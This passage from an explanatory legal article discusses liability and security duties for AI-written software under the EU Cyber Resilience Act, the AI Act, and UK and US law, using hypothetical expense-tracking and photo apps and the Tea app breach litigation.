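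The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Product liability applies after a product has done damage, while the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties that apply before and after sale. The Act covers hardware and software on the EU market that connect to another device or a network. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member country.

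The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and include the assessment in its technical documentation. Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, a version of the text with its definitions built in, makes clear that manufacturers include people who give their software away under their own name. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and the manufacturer must deal with new ones for a support period afterwards. The officer could not properly assess the photo app's risks alone, because that requires knowing how the app stores and protects the photos.

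Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Products already on the market by then are generally exempt from those later duties unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still applies to them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that manufacturers do not have to search their old products for faults, but they do have to report what they know about, even after they have stopped supporting the product.

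Many vibe-coded tools may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because they are websites. The act's introductory text excludes websites and cloud services that do not support a product such as a phone app. A web version of the photo app might therefore fall outside the act but still count as a product under the liability directive.

### Why the AI Act may not apply

Being written by AI does not make the expense tool an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The expense tool adds up claims by fixed rules, as it would if a person had written the same code.

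The expense tool probably does not meet the act's definition of an AI system, because it only applies fixed rules. The act's introductory text also excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". A lawyer could argue that this exclusion does not cover the tool, since an AI chose some of its rules, but the tool would still have to meet the definition for the act to apply.

The act's oversight rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply to code merely because an AI wrote it, though the company could easily assume they do. The coding agent is an AI system, but the code it writes is not necessarily one. If the officer added a model that reads receipts and flags employees who may be cheating, the tool would then contain an AI system, and using it to monitor staff could make it high-risk. *European Digital Compliance* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus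 on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the act's duties and timetable, so anyone in that position would need to check the current dates.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept most of the GDPR after it left the EU, so a British company would owe its employees much the same duties and have the same 72 hours to report a breach. Negligence would add little to a claim there, because the High Court saw no need in Warren v DSG Retail (2021) for a separate duty of care where data-protection law already applied.

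Britain differs on product liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not mention software, and it is unclear whether the act covers an app that a customer downloads. Northern Ireland is an exception because it must implement the EU directive by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A customer in Belfast who loses family photos may therefore have a claim that a customer in London does not.

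The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Every state has a data breach notification law, but many of these laws cover an account number only if it leaks with a code or password that gives access to the account. In some states, a leak of account numbers alone might not require notice. People who sue for damages in federal court also have to show concrete harm, which is difficult if nobody has yet misused the data.

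American companies still bear some responsibility. *Vibe coding, Real liability*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, warns that organizations must protect the personal information they collect whether an employee, a contractor or an AI wrote the application. The Vibeish, a website about vibe coding, points out that since January 2026, defendants in California cannot argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The site goes too far when it concludes that authors are liable for whatever their AI-written code does, because the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

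The nearest thing to an American test case is the litigation over Tea, a dating-advice app that had a large data breach in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) describes negligence claims against the company and allegations that it vibe coded the app. Those allegations are doubtful because Tea said the first breach exposed an old storage system with data from before February 2024, a year before Karpathy's post. Even a ruling against Tea might therefore reveal little about AI-written code.

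American companies may also need better records than most keep. According to Baker McKenzie's (2026) summary of an article by one of the law firm's lawyers, a company may have to document how it used AI coding tools to show, after a breach, that its security was reasonable. For the expense tool, those records would include the officer's requests, the test logs and the signed statements, and they would show that the last review was nine versions ago.
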